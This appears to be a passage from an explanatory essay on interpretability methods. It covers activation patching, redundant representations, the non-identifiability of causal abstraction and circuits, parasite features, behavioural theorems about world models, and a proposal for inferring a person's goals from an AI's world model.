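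At the line break, Gemma's activations may encode only a requirement, such as "rhymes with fear", before the model has chosen a word. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so their results don't show whether Gemma had already chosen one. Showing that would require swapping in a particular word and checking whether the line ends with that exact word.

Ma and Rui also looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to Gemma's line break. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, so testing heads one at a time would have missed them. Patching the three heads that attended most to the last word also had no measurable effect, but patching the top five together changed the rhyme 46% of the time, or 57% when the patch carried only information from the last word.

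## When several sets of variables pass the same tests

As with Gemma's rhyme, tests that change one component at a time can miss a decision. Suppose the robot's network stores its next action in three places and takes the action that at least two of them hold. All three hold "forward", and a researcher changes some of them to "wait".

| Copies changed to "wait" | Copies still holding "forward" | Action |
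|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Forward |
| Any one | 2 | Forward |
| Any two | 1 | Wait |
| All three | 0 | Wait |

Testing the three copies one at a time suggests that none of them matters, although together they determine the action. Three spare copies that nothing reads would give the same results. Changing any two at once distinguishes these cases, because it changes the action only if the copies are in use. However, a researcher who stops at the first pair that works will miss the third copy. Redundancy of this kind could explain why patching single layers changed GPT-OSS-20B's move in 0 of 456 runs. Searching for it requires many tests, since even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

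A failed single-site test can still show that an explanation is incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. If we keep one copy and fix the other at zero, the network behaves as before, so either copy alone looks like a complete explanation. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help us choose between them, because they are equally small. But an explanation that includes only the first copy wrongly predicts that setting it to zero when the input is 1 will change the output to 0. In the full network, the second copy keeps the output at 1, so only the explanation with both copies predicts every result.

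### The same activations in other coordinates

Several answers can also arise without any duplicates, because a researcher can describe the same activations in different ways. Suppose a layer holds the robot's plan $p$ (1 for forward, −1 for wait) and its record of the door $d$ (1 for open, −1 for shut). Replacing $d$ with the difference $q = d - p$ loses no information, since $d = q + p$. It does alter what it means to change only the plan:

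| | Plan $p$ | Door record $d$ | Difference $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change $p$, hold $d$ fixed | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Change $p$, hold $q$ fixed | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot waits after either edit, and a probe for the plan reads −1 both times. But the second edit also makes the network represent the door as shut, a side effect the engineer wanted to avoid. The second edit would even look less unusual on a check of the activations, because the robot seldom waits at an open door.

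As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, showing that a network and an algorithm agree under interventions therefore isn't enough to determine where the network represents each variable. A researcher also has to assign each variable its own block of coordinates.

### When any network implements any algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal way to search for blocks of coordinates that stand for a variable. The researcher writes down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether a door is open. An invertible function, called an alignment map, converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and the researcher assigns one block of them to the variable. The researcher then copies that block from one run into another, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these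 swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does when its variable is swapped in the same way.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task passes it perfectly on any network:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
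- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and activations to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Because each input has its own activations, the map can in effect identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's variable. After a swap, it can return activations that make the network give the required answer. A network that only reacts to the bright gap of the doorway would then count as calculating the value of each action and choosing the best, as long as the two methods choose the same actions.

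In practice, the maps succeeded even where the last assumption failed. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's intermediate variable was the order in which the names appear. The Pythia language models with 31 and 70 million weights never learned the task, but flexible maps still aligned the algorithm with them. Such maps also aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size they tested.

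The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that training will find it. In another task, one of the three algorithms stayed near 50% accuracy even with flexible maps, probably because the maps weren't large enough.

### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network meets the field's own standards. They used networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR, for example "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

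The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. The units in each circuit could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 different ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in all. The researchers then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded correctly to swaps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

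As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings that explained a network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units.

These networks are tiny, but there is some evidence from language models too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several accurate circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the network's size that some must produce nearly the same output. If the network's top answer leads by a clear margin, these small differences in output don't change the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures performed the same function in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

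Other results are less discouraging. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a group of neurons in pretrained models from three families, and found alternatives less often when the model was confident of its answer. In one of its experiments, though, ablating neurons by setting them to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the alternative circuits were not interchangeable, so further tests could presumably distinguish at least some of them.

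Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. An engineer who just wants the robot to stop can do without one, but not if the engineer also wants to leave the robot's record of the door unchanged, because two edits that produce the same behavior can differ in whether they change that record.

### Narrowing the list

The obvious reply to the theorem is to restrict the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which operations on the network we accept as evidence. Linear maps are the usual choice, and when the paper appeared, no pretrained language model was known to store a causal variable nonlinearly. But small recurrent networks sometimes store information nonlinearly, so a search limited to linear maps could miss a real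 variable.

The scores of linear maps also track the model's performance better than those of flexible maps. The Pythia model with 410 million weights began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can contribute part of the answer.

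*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can go wrong. For example, a unit added to a language model might register whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but have no connections to later layers. The model also has a direction that controls whether it writes "is" or "are". Patching along a direction halfway between the two lets a change of gender change the verb from singular to plural. The paper reports such features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The model normally uses the direction that controls the verb, unlike the dormant unit in the earlier example of a misleading patch.

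The same problem could arise with a robot. Suppose one unit is 1 when the ceiling lamp is on and −1 when it is off, but affects nothing downstream. Another unit holds the plan, with positive numbers meaning "forward", and is at −0.5 in both runs. Patching along the direction halfway between the two units, from a run with the lamp on into a run with the lamp off, adds 1 to both. This raises the plan to 0.5, and the robot goes forward. An experimenter can expose the mistake by switching on the real lamp, which doesn't change what the robot does.

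Another response is to require correct predictions in unfamiliar cases. When Sutter and Minder's team tested their flexible maps on names absent from the training data, accuracy was low. The maps had generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so a random split of the data would not have revealed this failure. For the robot, a researcher could fit the map in some corridors and test it in others with a different length and timer.

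Explaining the weights rules out some candidates without any patching. A unit with no outgoing connections can't carry a decision, even if a map uses it. The account of the Sokoban network is strong partly because Taufeeque and colleagues identified the weights that extend a path, and scaling up those weights let the network solve larger levels.

It's less clear what to expect when researchers repeat a search on networks trained from different random seeds. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate. The smallest set of units that carried the answer in at least nine of ten swaps had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. So a different result on a new seed doesn't show that the first was wrong. Because a flexible enough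 map succeeds on every seed, agreement across seeds doesn't confirm a result either, and testing the map on untrained networks is a better control for that flexibility.

He and colleagues also found a case with a unique answer. On a version of the names task, exactly one pair of attention heads was sufficient in each of five language models that differed only in their random seeds. GPT-2 small, which has the same architecture, needed three heads. When He and colleagues raised the threshold from 90% to 95%, some of the five models also needed three.

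### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can also test their methods on cases where they already know the right answer. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from a process that moves between four hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits one of six symbols at each step. He sorted the activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the states, and checked whether the clusters followed one another with the same probabilities as the states. The table gives the error, where 0 is perfect.

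| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the first row, an untrained network did about as well as the trained one, so the clusters reflect structure that was already available in the symbols. A comparison with shuffled labels alone would have made this result look like a success. Training clearly helped only in the second row.

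In this benchmark, the process that generated the data is known, but the algorithm the network learned is not. A researcher could make the algorithm known too by writing the weights by hand. For instance, they could build in a majority vote over three copies and test whether a search method finds all three.

### What behaviour can settle

Behaviour alone can't settle some questions about mechanism. He and colleagues constructed two systems with the same relation between input and output at a given delay. One is a network whose four units all feed into one another, and the other is a simple chain. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can't distinguish them, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

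He and colleagues generalise this with a quantity $D^*$, the average evidence per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one for which the claim is false. Establishing a claim with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ takes at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average. If $D^*$ is zero, no experiment of that kind can establish it. For $\alpha = 0.05$ the numerator is about 3, so 17 trials corresponds to about 0.18 per trial.

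The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows how much behaviour can reveal about an agent's knowledge of the world. Their method finds the point at which the agent switches from one option to another. Suppose the mouse on the ice can try as often as it likes, and going right succeeds with probability 0.75. The researcher sets it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can begin with one action and then succeed in at most $k$ of its next 20 attempts to go right, or begin with another action and then succeed in more than $k$. An ideal mouse chooses "more than $k$" up to $k = 14$, where its chance of meeting the goal is 62%, and "at most $k$" from $k = 15$, where its chance is 59%. The switch at 15 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.75.

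This works only if the agent is competent, though the proof requires competence at only $n$ such goals, not every goal of that depth. The environment's rules must also stay the same over time. The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If the door jammed once in a hundred attempts, an agent within 10% of the best possible on goals 51 sub-goals deep would know that probability only to within 0.02, twice the probability itself.

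*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* assumes the agent's failure rate is below one half, because a worse agent could choose between the alternatives by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states and the agent can achieve them by moving at random after its first action. The agent has to know the probabilities to choose that first action, but it never has to know which state it is in or whether it has succeeded.

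Richens and colleagues recover the environment's true probabilities, which may differ from what the agent believes. To recover the agent's beliefs instead, we have to assume that it performs well according to its own model. A robot that bumps into the door because it has misjudged the timer could still satisfy that assumption.

Neither version of the theorem shows where the model or the choice is inside the network. A robot with one copy of its decision and a robot with three copies that vote can have identical policies, so the method would extract the same world model from both. It would also extract that model from an enormous table listing the robots' action for every history and goal, even though no separate part of the table holds a forecast or a plan.

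### Finding an agent inside a world model

A world model may also contain other agents. Suppose a caretaker can open the corridor's door by pressing a button, and the robot's world model predicts when she will press it. Finding the caretaker's decision inside that model is a more general version of finding the robot's own.

Gillen and colleagues (2022) needed a solution to this problem for their proposal, in *Finding Goals in the World Model*, to make a powerful AI system pursue a person's goals. The proposed system resembles MuZero but has a larger world model and a stronger search. One program would find the person's policy in the world model, and another would infer the person's goals from that policy. The search would then look for actions that achieve those goals.

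To infer the goals, they ask how well the person's policy $\pi$ serves a possible utility function $U$ compared with policies $\pi'$ chosen at random:

$$g(\pi, U) = -\log_2 P_{\pi'}\big(V_U(\pi') \ge V_U(\pi)\big),$$

where $V_U$ is the expected utility. If one random policy in 1,024 would do at least as well, the score is 10. The method favours utility functions that are simple and on which the person scores highly. A person who makes mistakes then gets a lower score, instead of a complicated utility function under which every mistake was intended.

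Calculating the score requires replacing the caretaker's policy with many others and rerunning the world model each time. In a mechanised causal graph, this is an intervention on the mechanism of her decision. It's easy in a simulator whose programmers wrote the caretaker as a separate piece of code, but in a neural network, the activations that predict her behaviour may also predict the door's. Overwriting one predicted button press isn't enough, because a policy determines what she would do in every situation. Gillen and colleagues wrote that it was unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in a neural world model. After finishing the project, Gillen called identifying the computations and replacing the policy the key difficulty.

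Looking for the agent that becomes active when the system talks to the person might locate the caretaker, but it wouldn't provide a way to replace her policy. One commenter suggested this method, asking why a tool that can find agents would need so much mathematics to pick out the right one.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, Vanessa Kosoy's formal theory of agents that are part of the physical world, offers a theoretical solution. It starts from an agent's joint beliefs about physics and the outputs of computations. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations are running. As Gillen and colleagues explain it, the transform counts a computation as having run exactly when what the agent knows rules out a different output for that computation.

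If an agent believes that a door opens exactly when a certain program outputs 1, and it knows that the door is open, then an output of 0 would contradict what it knows. On this approach, that means the program ran. A program that nothing in the world depends on could have had any output without contradicting what the agent knows, so it did not run. The approach also seems to avoid the problem with the majority vote. If three places in a network hold the output of the same program, supposing a different output changes all three at once, and the action changes with them.

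The transform requires beliefs that already relate computations to physics as input, but a trained network provides only activations and weights, and no practical method translates these into such beliefs. Even given a list of the running computations, one would still have to pick out the right agent. Gillen and colleagues warn that chess programs, evolution or thermometers might score higher than people and appear to have simpler goals. They implemented only a small example of inferring goals, with a few possible policies, utility functions and environments, in which the agent was separate from its environment from the start.
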